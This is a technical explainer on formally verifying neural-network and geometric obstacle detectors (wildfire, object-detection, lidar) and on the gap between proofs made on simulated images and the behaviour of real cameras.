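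Two networks with different architectures and training data may still make the same errors. Hu and colleagues tested ResNet18 on 5,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, and it misclassified 163. CLIP, which has a different architecture and learned from captioned images, also misclassified 18 of those 163, or 11%. Its error rate on the whole test set was only 1.2%, so if the two networks' errors were unrelated, one would expect about two shared errors. Some of the photographs may be unclear or wrongly labelled, and neither network is an obstacle detector, but the result is a reason not to multiply two error rates as if they were independent. CLIP correctly classified the other 145 images, so a second network can be very useful for finding errors, even if it is a doubtful basis for proving that none remain.

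Using several specification networks could narrow the gap. An engineer can require an alarm whenever *any* of them detects an obstacle, and prove this separately for each one. The detector can then miss only obstacles that all of them miss. But the detector must also reproduce every false alarm that any of them gives.

A vote is less demanding, but it can excuse real errors. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), Afzal, Gupta and colleagues used nine networks in place of a human expert to judge altered pictures of digits. A verifier had found 695 pictures in which a small change altered a classifier's answer. Sometimes the new answer was reasonable, for example when a 0 now looked like a 6. The team counted an answer as reasonable if at least three of the nine networks chose it, which excused 48 of the 695.

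Afzal and colleagues then looked at the pictures themselves and found that 13 of the 48 excused answers were real errors and 44 of the 647 supposed errors were reasonable answers. By these counts, 79 of the 695 counterexamples (11.4%) were not real errors, slightly below the 12.86% that the paper reports. They also weakened the property to allow any answer that the vote had accepted for the original picture. Only 22 of the 682 counterexamples to this version (3.2%) were not real errors.

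For an obstacle detector, the 13 wrongly excused errors would matter most, because each could be a missed obstacle that the engineers dismissed. A person can check 48 pictures in a few minutes, so there is little reason to let the vote decide. But a person can review only the counterexamples that a verifier returns, and these never include an obstacle that both f and h miss.

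## What has been checked on real detectors and recorded sensor data?

A distant wildfire is much easier to define than a pedestrian. In an infrared image taken from an aircraft, a young fire covers less than one pixel, so its appearance depends almost entirely on how the camera's optics blur a point of light. Engineers can measure that blur and write it as a function. In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) used this function to check a wildfire detector that the Israeli company Elbit Systems has built into an operational airborne system.

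The system contains two networks. A search network cuts suspicious patches out of the infrared images. A classifier then compares each patch with the same patch of ground in an earlier image and computes a confidence value. The system raises an alarm if this value exceeds a threshold τ. Refaeli and colleagues checked only the classifier, which has 92,481 parameters and takes two images of 25 by 25 pixels. Subtracting τ from the confidence value gives a score that, as usual, is positive for an alarm.

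### Planting a fire in a recorded image

Elbit's engineers train and test the classifier by adding artificial fires to images recorded on flights over land with no fire. This addition is simple enough to become a layer of the network. Suppose three background pixels have brightnesses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and a fire of strength s spreads a quarter, a half and a quarter of its energy over them. The pixels become

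0.2 + 0.25s, 0.3 + 0.5s, 0.1 + 0.25s.

Refaeli and colleagues put a layer in front of the classifier that computes each of the 1,250 pixel values as a single input, s, times a weight, plus a constant. The weights are the fire's pattern, and the constants are the background. The verifier then works on a network with one input instead of 1,250.

They used it to check whether a brighter fire can get a lower score than the original one (s = 1), for strengths up to s = 2. This can happen in 877 of the 2,011 backgrounds they tried, and they proved that it cannot in the other 1,134.

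A lower score does not necessarily mean a missed fire. If the score drops from 3 to 2.9, the classifier violates the property but still raises the alarm. If the original fire scores −1, the property can hold while the classifier misses the fire at every strength. The result shows that the classifier responds unexpectedly to brightness, but not whether it misses fires.

### Every position, blur and brightness

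The other property in the study has the same form as the presence property. For a recorded background b, it requires

for all (x, y, σ, I) in the range: f(b + I · ψ(x, y, σ)) ≥ 0.

Here x and y give the fire's position within the central pixel, from −0.5 to 0.5 in each direction, and I is the fire's brightness. The number σ describes how widely the optics spread the light, which varies slightly from one sensor to the next. The function ψ, supplied by the sensor's manufacturer, turns x, y and σ into a pattern of 5 by 5 pixels, outside which the fire's energy is negligible.

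Verifiers cannot handle ψ directly, so the team trained a small network with 18,521 parameters to approximate it. A fixed layer adds the network's 25 output values to the middle of the background and passes the result to the classifier. The combined network has four inputs, each with a physical meaning.

| Property | Inputs that vary | Proved | Counterexample found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
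| A brighter fire never scores lower | 1 | 1,134 | 877 | 0 |
| Every fire in the range raises the alarm | 4 | 548 | 212 | 1,251 |

The classifier was the same, but the extra inputs made the problem far harder. The team settled every brightness query in under five minutes on one processor. For the alarm property, 62% of the queries timed out even with four hours per background on a graphics processor. Finding a counterexample took 44 seconds on average and a proof took 2.2 hours.

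The paper gives two totals for these queries. The description of the set-up says there were 1,698, but the results add up to 2,011. The larger total is probably right because it reproduces the reported average time of 2,188 seconds, though only if each timed-out query counts as zero seconds. Counting each timed-out query as four hours raises the average to about 3.1 hours and the total computation time to more than 6,000 hours.

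The 212 counterexamples are probably the most useful result for the engineers, who had already used random simulated tests to set the lowest brightness in the range at a level they thought the classifier could detect. But for about a tenth of the backgrounds, the verifier found a fire within the range that the classifier misses. The team is tracing such failures to particular background textures and fire patterns, and uses them to choose new training data.

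### What the 548 proofs leave out

Each proof holds for one recorded background. The next image the aircraft takes will have a different background, and at 2.2 hours per proof, nobody can repeat the check in flight. The success rate is also hard to extrapolate because, although 72% of the 760 backgrounds that the verifier settled passed, the 1,251 unsettled ones may well be the harder cases.

The network that imitates the blur has not been verified, though Refaeli and colleagues plan to verify it in later work. Its error was below the sensor's noise level in training and on separate validation data, but could be larger between the tested points. Unlike a specification network for stop signs, it imitates a known function, so an engineer can calculate its error at any point. If the error never exceeded e in any pixel, and the score changed by at most L per unit of pixel change, proving f ≥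 L · e instead of f ≥ 0 would also prove the property for the true blur.

The proofs also assume that the search network has cut out the patch with the fire. If it has not, the classifier never receives that patch. Outsiders cannot judge how demanding the property is, because the ranges of blur and brightness are confidential.

The study includes no absence property. Nothing varies in a recorded image without a fire, so running the classifier on it once shows whether it raises a false alarm. Elbit's engineers measured the scores on extensive recordings without fires and set τ to meet a required average rate of false alarms. The study therefore proves that fires won't be missed against some backgrounds, but has only statistical evidence about false alarms.

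### Detectors that draw boxes

The wildfire classifier returns one number per patch. Most detectors for road scenes return boxes, each with a position, a size and a label such as "pedestrian", so an engineer has to decide how closely a box must match an obstacle to count as detecting it. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted box and the true box, divided by the total area they cover. A common rule requires an IoU above 0.5.

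Suppose the true box measures 10 by 10 pixels and the detector draws a box of the same size 3 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 70 pixels and together cover 130, so the IoU is 0.54 and the obstacle counts as found. If the box is 4 pixels off, the IoU is 60/140, or 0.43, and the obstacle counts as missed.

Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, add this rule to the detector as extra layers. To avoid a division, which most verifiers do not support, they compute

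z = shared area − 0.5 · total area.

This number is above 0 exactly when the IoU is above 0.5. In the example, z is 5 for the box that is 3 pixels off and −10 for the one that is 4 pixels off. With z in place of the score, "no missed object" means z > 0 for every image in the input region. The paper calls the condition linear, but the shared area is a width times a height, and both depend on the image, so the verifier still has to handle a product of two unknowns.

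The formula needs the true box, which is the main reason such proofs have covered only small changes to given images. A hand-drawn box, like the label in local robustness, stays correct if each pixel changes slightly. But if the pedestrian takes a step, the true box moves, and someone has to specify its new location. The wildfire study avoids this problem because its position is an input.

The IoU rule is also a poor measure of danger. A 15-by-15-pixel box that encloses the 10-by-10 obstacle has an IoU of 0.44, so the rule counts the obstacle as missed, although a car that avoided the box would also avoid the obstacle. Some of the failures Elboher and colleagues show are of this kind.

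### Proofs smaller than one brightness step

Elboher and colleagues trained three detectors. One finds digits in 90×90-pixel images, and another finds traffic signs in 64×64-pixel images. These two have about 2 million parameters each. The third finds runways in 224×224-pixel aerial images and has 16.9 million parameters.

All three detectors always draw exactly one box, so they cannot report that an image is empty, and nobody can state an absence property for them. The general formula for several objects requires every true box to match a drawn box. The team did not check this version because detectors for several objects also remove duplicate boxes, a step the team had not formalised.

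For the digits and runways, they compared their method with an earlier one by Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus, which carries lower and upper limits through the IoU calculation. For the Airbus method, the table shows the results of the best version.

| Detector | Method | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Elboher and colleagues | 183 | 240 | 257 |
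| Digits | Airbus | 240 | 0 | 440 |
| Runways | Elboher and colleagues | 135 | 259 | 286 |
| Runways | Airbus | 263 | 0 | 457 |

Elboher and colleagues emphasise that they settled about 70% more cases, which is true because the Airbus method never looks for counterexamples. But the Airbus method produced more *proofs* on both detectors, in a small fraction of the time. (One of the runway counts for Elboher and colleagues is probably 40 too low, since the row adds up to 680 instead of 720, but correcting it would not change the order.)

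Many of the runway counterexamples may also come mainly from errors the detector already makes on the original photographs. Its average IoU on unaltered test images is 0.52, barely above the required 0.5, and any photograph with an IoU below 0.5 is a counterexample without any change to its pixels.

The image changes covered by successful proofs can be extremely small. For the traffic signs, Elboher and colleagues proved all 100 cases with ε = 0.0001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one brightness step of an ordinary camera (1/255) is 39 times as large. The only image in the proved region that such a camera could record is therefore the original photograph, and running the detector once on it would have been nearly as informative. With ε = 0.01, about two and a half steps, the team found counterexamples in 4 of the 100 cases, and in 58 when they required an IoU of 0.7 instead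 of 0.5.

A study with Boeing ran into the same limit on a larger classifier. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, examined a network that looks for obstacles in front of an aircraft. It has about 100,000 neurons and takes colour images of 255 by 255 pixels, or 195,075 numbers. They tested 20 images with a limit of two hours each:

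| Largest change per pixel value | Proved | Counterexample found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Only the last row allows changes of at least one brightness step, and it has no proofs.

The counterexamples are less worrying than they look. The network labels an image "vehicle" or "person" if it is confident enough, and "novel object" otherwise. In the counterexample that Kouvaros and colleagues describe, the label changed from "vehicle" to "novel object", but a pilot would want to avoid the object under either label. The network has no label for an empty runway, so it cannot mistake an obstacle for one, which would be the most serious error. A property that only requires the label to stay the same does not distinguish harmless changes from dangerous ones. Kouvaros and colleagues call for specifications that go beyond local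 robustness, especially for perception.

### Several boxes at once

The 2026 verification competition included a property closer to what a vehicle needs. The competition's simplified YOLO detector, as Ladner and colleagues describe it, takes colour images of 52 by 52 pixels and divides each into a 13 by 13 grid. It proposes five boxes per cell, 845 in total, each with a confidence value. The property requires that at least one box still detect the same object with enough confidence under any allowed change to the pixels.

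A counterexample therefore has to make every suitable box fail at once, which is harder than shifting a single box. The confidence values also allow an absence property, which would require all 845 boxes to stay below the threshold when no obstacle is present, but the benchmark does not include it.

Its property applies to the boxes the network outputs, before duplicate removal. That step can delete a correct box when two people stand close together, so a proof about the 845 boxes does not guarantee that both people appear in the final list.

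The benchmark has 72 problems and allows an average of five minutes for each. A detector from Collins Aerospace is closer to real use, with 1.8 million parameters and about 1.2 million input values. The competition included only six problems for it, outside the main track, and allowed an hour for each. Another benchmark, based on a YOLO traffic sign detector, lets only two inputs vary.

### When the sensor measures distance

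A lidar sends out laser beams and measures how far each one travels before it hits something. For a network that takes these distances as inputs, an obstacle ahead appears as a low number.

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, worked with the TurtleBot 3, a small wheeled robot. Its controller has nine inputs: seven lidar readings, taken 30 degrees apart, and the angle and distance to a target. Two layers of 16 ReLUs follow, and three outputs score the actions "forward", "left" and "right". For an obstacle straight ahead, the precondition is

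0.135 ≤ front reading ≤ 0.185, all other readings between 0.2 and 1,

in metres. The distance to the target is also between 0.2 and 1, on the network's own scale, and the angle can take any value. The postcondition is that "forward" does not get the highest score. A reading below 0.135 is impossible because the lidar sits in the middle of the robot, and at 0.185 or less the robot will hit the obstacle within two steps. The limit of 0.2 for the other beams ensures that the robot has room to turn.

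This is a complete presence property for one beam, written as a single box with nine inputs. Amir and colleagues wrote two more for the beams on either side. Almost all of the inputs in this box are realistic, because the robot has no map and may meet almost any combination of readings, whereas a box of images is mostly noise.

The team trained the controllers with three standard methods and kept the 780 that had a success rate of at least 96% during training. Of these, 752 violated at least one of the three collision properties. Most checks took seconds, and tests on a real robot confirmed that controllers with violations behaved badly.

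In the same experiment, the verifier found 2,126 violations. A standard search method that follows the slope of the network's outputs found 1,421, missing about a third of them.

The 28 controllers that passed warrant less confidence than the word "verified" suggests. To compare the three training methods fairly, Amir and colleagues counted a violation only if "forward" beat both other actions by a set amount. They set this amount above the winner's lead in 75% of the decisions they sampled. A controller could therefore pass and still drive into an obstacle, as long as "forward" won by less than that amount. A safety margin would do the opposite and require "forward" to lose by a set amount. The rule does make the 752 failures more convincing, because a narrow win for "forward" was not enough to count as a violation.

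A controller that never moves forward satisfies all three collision properties, so the team also tested for excessive caution. They checked whether controllers could get stuck turning on the spot, and only two of the 780 passed these tests as well. For those two, they calculated how far away an obstacle must be before the robot will drive towards it. One needed slightly more than 0.42 metres and the other 0.88. This distance is a useful substitute for an absence property because it measures how much caution restricts the robot, instead of giving only a yes or no.

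The guarantee covers only obstacles that the beams hit. At a distance of 18.5 centimetres, neighbouring beams are almost 10 centimetres apart, so a chair leg can fit between them. The readings then show a clear path, so a property defined on the readings cannot require an alarm for the chair leg.

An input region can be badly chosen even when the inputs have physical meanings. Kouvaros and colleagues also checked a Boeing network that predicts runway collisions from the positions, headings and speeds of an aircraft and another vehicle. They took 50 simulated situations that led to a collision and required the warning to persist under small changes to all eight numbers. Allowing larger changes raised the number of failures from two to five. They suspect that the larger regions include situations in which the vehicles would miss each other, where the network may be right not to warn. Because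 the inputs are physical quantities, an engineer could at least calculate which situations end in a collision and exclude the others.

### A proof without a neural network

In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), Bansal, Kim and colleagues avoided the difficulty of verifying a neural network by analysing Depth Clustering, a conventional algorithm that uses geometry to find obstacles in lidar data. They derived exactly which obstacles the algorithm can detect.

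The lidar on a car's roof sends out a column of beams at different angles. The algorithm starts with the lowest beam, which it assumes hits the road, and works upwards. It calculates the slope of the line between each pair of neighbouring points. The slope is 0 degrees on a flat road and 90 degrees on an upright surface. If the slope changes by more than a threshold, for example 10 degrees, the algorithm marks an obstacle.

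Suppose the lidar is 2 metres above the road and an upright box stands 20 metres away. One beam hits the road at 19 metres, and the next two are 0.1 and 0.3 metres above the road when they reach 20 metres. If the box is 0.2 metres tall, only the lower of these two beams hits it. The line from the point on the road to the point on the box rises 0.1 metres over 1 metre, a slope of about 6 degrees, so the algorithm classifies the box as road. If the box is 0.3 metres tall, both beams hit it, one directly above the other. The slope between those two points is 90 degrees, so the algorithm detects the box.

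The theorem states this in general. Let D be the distance to the obstacle, G the distance at which the last beam before it hits the road, and H₁ and H₂ the heights at which the next two beams reach distance D. With a threshold of 10 degrees, the algorithm detects an upright obstacle of height h exactly when

h ≥ H₂, or H₁ ≤ h < H₂ and H₁ / (D − G) > tan 10°.

All of these numbers except h and D come from the sensor's design. For the 64-beam lidar on Waymo's self-driving cars, Bansal and colleagues calculated that the minimum height stays below half a metre at every distance up to 75 metres. They also extended the theorem to sloping roads, tilted surfaces and obstacles that hang above the ground, and derived limits on the slope error caused by noisy distance readings.

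The definition of an obstacle here requires a height, a width and a distance, but no label. Bansal and colleagues argue that a vehicle can avoid a collision without knowing what the obstacle is, and that classification can even interfere with avoiding it. In a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the car's software kept changing its label for a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions. Every beam that hits something must return a measurable signal, which rules out fog, heavy rain and very shiny, dark or transparent surfaces. The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it, about 18 centimetres at 75 metres. At least one beam must also hit the road in front of the obstacle, so with this lidar the guarantee doesn't cover obstacles closer than 6.7 metres. Bansal and colleagues suggest adding sensors lower on the car to detect those.

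### 7,565 obstacles from Waymo's recordings

To test the algorithm, Bansal and colleagues randomly picked 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public recordings. The scenes contain 98,224 labelled obstacles, counted separately in each frame. After the team removed those that were too close or posed no risk of collision, 7,565 remained.

Their rule for a successful detection is better suited to safety than IoU. It allows the algorithm to place an obstacle too close, which only makes the car more cautious, or too far away by at most 10 centimetres plus 5% of the distance. The detection must also cover at least 75% of the obstacle's width as projected onto the road.

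An automatic check found that 7,402 obstacles met the rule and 163 did not. The researchers examined each of the 163 and concluded that none was a missed obstacle. They attributed 153 to human-drawn labels that were larger than the real object or out of place, and the other 10 to the algorithm splitting one vehicle into two boxes.

This is good evidence, but it is weaker than zero misses in 7,565 independent tests would be, because the same vehicle appears in many consecutive frames and the people who judged the doubtful cases knew which answer would support their theorem. If inaccurate labels caused 153 of the 163 apparent misses, an automatic test that relies on such labels can greatly overstate how often a good detector fails.

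Neither the theorem nor the test covers false alarms. A bush, a cloud of steam or a plastic bag can reflect laser beams as a child does, and the algorithm cannot distinguish between them.

*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) uses the same algorithm as a safety layer for an air taxi, because that layer must be open to complete analysis and deep learning did not yet meet that requirement. Landing breaks one of the algorithm's assumptions, since the lowest beam may hit an obstacle on the landing site instead of the ground. The software therefore compares the measured distance with the distance expected from the aircraft's position and detects the obstacle when the two differ. If the landing site is still out of range, every beam that returns must have hit an obstacle.

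### What each kind of input lets an engineer state

| Input | Definition of an obstacle | What one proof covers | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared patch | A point of light with a known blur | All positions, blurs and brightnesses in a range | The background |
| Photograph | Whatever a person outlined | Slight changes to each pixel | The obstacle's position and appearance |
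| Seven distance readings | A reading of at most 0.185 m | All combinations of readings in a box | Nothing stands between the beams |
| Lidar column | Anything above a minimum height | All heights and distances within range | Every beam returns a signal |

The regions are widest when the sensor measures something close to what the property is about. A collision depends on distance, which a lidar measures, so the formula can use the data almost directly. A camera measures brightness, which is close to what matters for detecting a distant fire but only loosely related to whether a pedestrian is in the way.

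The order is partly reversed for the absence property. A lidar rule has to raise the alarm for every solid object of sufficient size, so it cannot guarantee that a plastic bag won't trigger one. A camera network can learn to ignore the bag, but nobody has written a formula for this. Bansal and colleagues suggest using both, with the lidar algorithm checking for obstacles the network missed. The camera network would then need no proof for obstacles that the lidar theorem covers, but the car would still depend on the network in fog, at close range and for objects too low for the lidar to detect.

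## Does a proof about synthetic images hold for a real camera?

A proof that covers every image a simulator can draw carries over to a camera only if the camera's images stay close to simulated ones. To see how close, suppose that every real image x with an obstacle in the danger zone lies within ε of some simulated image g(s) that also has one. As before, the distance between two images is the largest change in any one pixel. If a verifier has proved that the score is at least m on all those simulated images, and the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

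f(x) ≥ f(g(s)) − L · ε ≥ m − L · ε.

The real obstacle therefore raises the alarm if ε is below m/L. With m = 0.5 and L = 10, ε must be below 0.05, or about 12 brightness steps out of 255.

The three-pixel column with the sliding white obstacle shows what happens when the condition fails. Its detector, f(x) = 2b + 4c − 2.5, has a margin of 0.5 and an L of 6, so it tolerates an ε of up to about 0.08. The grey obstacle it missed, with b = 0 and c = 0.5, is 0.25 away from the closest simulated obstacle image (b = 0.25, c = 0.75), about three times that limit.

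Better training cannot raise this tolerance, m/L, above d/2, where d is the smallest distance between an obstacle image and a clear image. This is because the margin m and slope L always satisfy 2m ≤ L · d. If the faintest obstacle differs from a clear image by 0.1, the simulator has to match real images to within 0.05, whatever the network.

An engineer can avoid estimating L by having a verifier prove that f(g(s) + δ) > 0 for every change δ of at most ε per pixel. But this gives each pixel its own free input again, and the main reason for using a simulator was to remove those inputs.

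### Why nobody can prove ε

A verifier can establish the margin and the slope because they are properties of fixed networks. But ε depends on every image that cameras will ever record, and no formula describes those images. Girard-Satabin and colleagues require simulated images to be realistic and sufficiently diverse, and concede that a more precise requirement would be difficult to state.

An engineer can estimate ε by taking n real obstacle images, searching the simulator for the closest scene to each, and recording the largest distance. If the search misses the closest scene, the estimate can only become more cautious. If the n images are independent, the engineer can be 95% confident that at most about 3/n of real obstacle images drawn the same way are further than this from every simulated scene, and therefore that the detector misses at most about 3/n of such images.

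But if the detector ran on the same images without a miss, that would support the same limit without a proof, as with a specification network. Using the distances saves work mainly when developers retrain often, because the distances don't depend on the detector and only the margin and the slope have to be proved again.

Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how similar two images look. Shifting the edge of a white van by one pixel can change the pixels there by almost 1, which is 20 times the tolerance in the first example, though no person would notice. A pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road may differ from the background by only 0.04. If the simulator contains the same empty road and the absence property holds with a margin of 0.5, the score for the real image is at most −0.5 + 10 · 0.04 = −0.1, so the proof guarantees that the detector misses this pedestrian.

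Simulated images can differ from the real images they are meant to match, even when the street is carefully reconstructed. In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) rebuilt recorded drives inside a digital twin, a simulator copy of two urban districts in South Korea. They placed each vehicle at its recorded position, chose the most similar model from a library and estimated the position of the sensors. The corners of the simulated vehicles were still off by an average of 0.565 metres.

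The renders had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 9.06 decibels against the photographs, which corresponds to a typical pixel difference of about 0.35. The largest pixel difference in an image is at least as big as the typical one, so ε would have to be at least 0.35 for such a pair. Because ε must be less than d/2, the transfer condition could hold only if obstacle images and clear images were more than 0.7 apart, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. Lim and colleagues were not looking for the closest possible image, and other scene settings might produce a closer match, but probably not one seven times closer.

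### Detectors on matched images

The transfer condition is sufficient but not necessary. A detector may work well on real images that are far from any simulated one, so its behaviour is worth measuring directly. Lim and colleagues ran three detectors, all trained on real photographs, on the same scenes in three forms. The table gives their mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses objects, misplaces them or raises false alarms.

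| Detector | Photographs | Renders | Renders made photorealistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 52.2 | 24.8 | 32.0 |
| DETR3D | 53.4 | 30.8 | 37.0 |
| PETR | 60.4 | 31.1 | 35.5 |

The detectors kept only about half of their score on the plain renders. Redrawing the renders with a diffusion model to look like photographs recovered part of the loss. Some of the remaining loss comes from the misplaced vehicles, because Lim and colleagues compared the detections with the vehicles' true positions in the recording.

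The opposite direction, from simulated to real images, matters more for a proof, because a developer would train and verify on simulated images and then drive with a real camera. FCOS3D scored 6.9 on real images after training only on renders, compared with 37.6 after training on photographs of the same scenes. A detector trained only on renders could therefore have a valid proof for simulated images and still be nearly useless on the road.

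Training on the photorealistic versions raised the score to 33.9, so the look of the renders caused much of the problem. But a proof about those images would have to include the diffusion model, which runs 50 steps per image. The generators in the emergency braking proofs were much smaller, and one had only 29,000 parameters.

Developers also can't judge a simulator by how real its images look. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, compared ten image generators on 96 images from only three scenes in KITTI, a set of driving recordings. One of the networks they tested marks the drivable part of the road. Its answers on real and generated images agreed most for the generator with the largest pixel errors, which averaged 0.29 against 0.09 for the best generator.

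Matching outputs on real and synthetic images may not be enough either. A detector might rely on the sharp outline that a renderer gives every pedestrian, and a proof about rendered images would not reveal this. Safaei and colleagues searched for small changes to each image that shifted the network's output, and mapped where those changes fell. On 60 further pairs of real and generated images, from two other scenes, the similarity of these maps was almost unrelated to the similarity of the outputs, with correlations between −0.07 and −0.02.

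This is a warning rather than a measurement of risk, because none of the three networks detects obstacles, and for two of them, computing the maps another way changed the ranking of the generators. As a partial remedy, Girard-Satabin and colleagues suggest proving the same property for several simulators. That would expose a detector that relies on a quirk of one renderer, but not a detector that relies on a quirk all the renderers share.

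*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the simulation-to-reality gap. It distinguishes between simulators that create false confidence because they are easier than real driving and simulators whose unrealistic flaws cause failures that never occur on the road. Only 61 of the studies report more than one kind of measurement, such as sensor images together with driving behaviour or safety outcomes. It is therefore still hard to tell which differences between simulated and real images change the result of a safety test.

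### Sensors and surfaces

Some of the gap comes from the sensor. Random noise is the easiest part to include in a proof because it changes each pixel by a small amount, which ε allows. Blur and compression change pixels most at edges, where the change may be far more than 0.05. Glare can turn a large part of the image white, which no small ε covers. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving? (2024)* reports that the neural renderers of the time could not reproduce lens flare or water spray.

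A different camera position can also make a detector less accurate. In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025), detectors lost 19.6% of their mAP on average when the camera setup differed from the one in training. A proof for one car therefore needs repeating for a car model with a different camera position, even if the detector and the simulator stay the same.

Simulated data from distance sensors also differs from real data. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) describes digital twins of two intersections, in Hannover and Los Angeles, for training detectors on simulated lidar data. The simulated frames had about 220,000 points each, while the real test frames had 50,000. The simulated objects were also smaller and sparser than real ones. These faults can be corrected, and in the study most of the achievable improvement came from repairing the twins rather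 than changing the detector.

The appearance of the surroundings contributes a lot to the gap between synthetic and real images. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) measured structural similarity to real camera images. Fully simulated images with obstacles scored 0.21 out of 1, while mixed-reality images, which combine real and virtual elements, scored 0.93. This supports the wildfire study's method of adding artificial fires to recorded backgrounds, although a point of light is much easier to add convincingly than a pedestrian.

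*DrivIng* (Rößle, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a larger resource for such comparisons. It combines recordings of an 18-kilometre route by day, at dusk and at night with a digital twin that has over 1,200 buildings and 10,000 traffic signs. The twin can replay the recorded traffic frame by frame, so an engineer could use it to sample ε for thousands of images. But the twin's vehicles come from the simulator's limited stock of models, and Rößle and colleagues tested their detectors only on the real recordings.

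### Obstacles nobody put in the simulator

The twins of the two intersections also lacked walking pedestrians. A presence property over all their scenes would therefore never require a detector to recognise a pedestrian, and many detectors that cannot do so would still satisfy it.

The omission of chains across driveways is harder to spot than the omission of pedestrians. The robotaxi company Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles after its cars collided with chains, gates and similar barriers, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), held by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The regulator asked about seven collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more, the last in December 2024. Nobody was injured. All the recalled vehicles already had new software by the time Waymo filed the recall in May 2025.

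The record attributes the collisions to how the software detected the object or how it responded, so they may not all be perception failures. Waymo had identified chains as an area for improvement before the regulator opened its investigation, so chains were not completely unforeseen. But by then the cars had been driving with the problem for some time, and a simulator built before the first collision could easily have left chains out.

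The alarm proof doesn't cover an obstacle that the synthetic images leave out, and a proof about the empty road can even guarantee that the detector ignores it. Suppose a detector takes images 64 pixels wide from a camera with a 60-degree view. At 11 metres, each pixel covers about 20 centimetres, so a chain 2 centimetres thick fills a tenth of a pixel. If the chain's brightness differs from the road's by 0.4, it changes the pixel by only 0.04. As with the pedestrian in dark clothes, a proof that the detector stays silent on the empty road despite pixel changes this small also proves that it ignores the chain. A runtime monitor that looks for unfamiliar images would probably not react either, because the image is almost identical to an ordinary one.

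A property about objects of at least a minimum height does not cover hazards such as flooded lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns flooded lanes on which a Waymo car might slow down but not stop. The car did detect the hazard in that case, but the property would not have required it to.

### Counting failures on real images

Testing on real images avoids the simulator altogether. If a detector misses a share p of obstacle images, the probability that it misses none of n independently drawn ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest p that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

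(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

A perfect result on 3,000 images supports a miss rate of at most 0.1%. Supporting a rate of at most one in ten million takes 30 million images without a miss. One miss in n images raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the same claim would need about 47 million images.

At 30 frames a second, a camera records 30 million frames in under 12 days, but thousands of them may show the same person, so it is safer to count each pedestrian once. Rößle and colleagues labelled 758 pedestrians in 105 minutes of driving. At that rate, one car would need almost eight years of non-stop driving to encounter 30 million pedestrians, and a fleet of 1,000 cars would need about three days. Even with the fleet, somebody would have to find and label every pedestrian, including those the detector missed.

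The numbers are much worse for rare obstacles. The same recordings contain only five people using wheelchairs or similar aids, none of them at night, and six animals. At the same level of confidence, a detector that found all five people could still miss up to 45% of such people.

Lambertenghi and colleagues cite an estimate that a developer would need hundreds of millions of kilometres of road tests to show that a self-driving system causes no more deaths than human drivers. They add that a software change can require new evidence. If engineers retrain a detector on the images it missed, those images can no longer count towards the limit, so the engineers need new ones.

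### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Real detectors miss obstacles, so a developer may prefer to choose a tolerable miss rate and set the alarm threshold to achieve it. Conformal risk control sets the threshold using a modest number of labelled images. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the first step of a method that also corrects the position and label of each box.

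The developer picks a budget α, for example 10%, and runs the detector on n calibration images. For each threshold, lᵢ is the share of obstacles missed in image i. The method picks the highest threshold for which

(l₁ + … + lₙ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 calibration images, each containing one obstacle, and an allowed miss rate of 10%, the detector may miss at most nine obstacles. The extra 1 in the formula covers the worst case for the next image, in which the detector misses everything in it. If the next image comes from the same source as the calibration images, it is equally likely to be any one of the 100. Its expected miss rate is then at most the average over all 100, which is within the 10% limit.

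This works for any detector, however large, because the method uses only the detector's outputs, but it still needs a lot of data. The left side of the formula is never below 1/(n + 1), so an allowed miss rate of one in ten million requires about ten million calibration images with no misses. That is fewer than the 30 million above because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over all possible calibration sets, while the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence for the test set used.

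Lowering the threshold also won't help if the detector proposes no box at any confidence for an obstacle such as a chain.

The most demanding assumption is that future images come from the same source as the calibration images. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tested a standard YOLO detector when this assumption fails, with a lenient limit of 20% missed objects. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, the detector missed 28–36% of objects at night. With a separate threshold for each condition, it stayed within the limit, but at night it produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, more than any vehicle could brake for.

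Separate thresholds also require the car to know which condition it is in, and the weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably detect fog. Without that knowledge, the available theory still allows calibration and future images to differ, but it raises the limit on the miss rate by an amount that depends on how different they are. If 2% of the calibration images show fog and today's drive is entirely in fog, the limit rises above 100% and guarantees nothing. In most cases nobody knows how large the difference is, so it plays much the same role as ε does in a proof.

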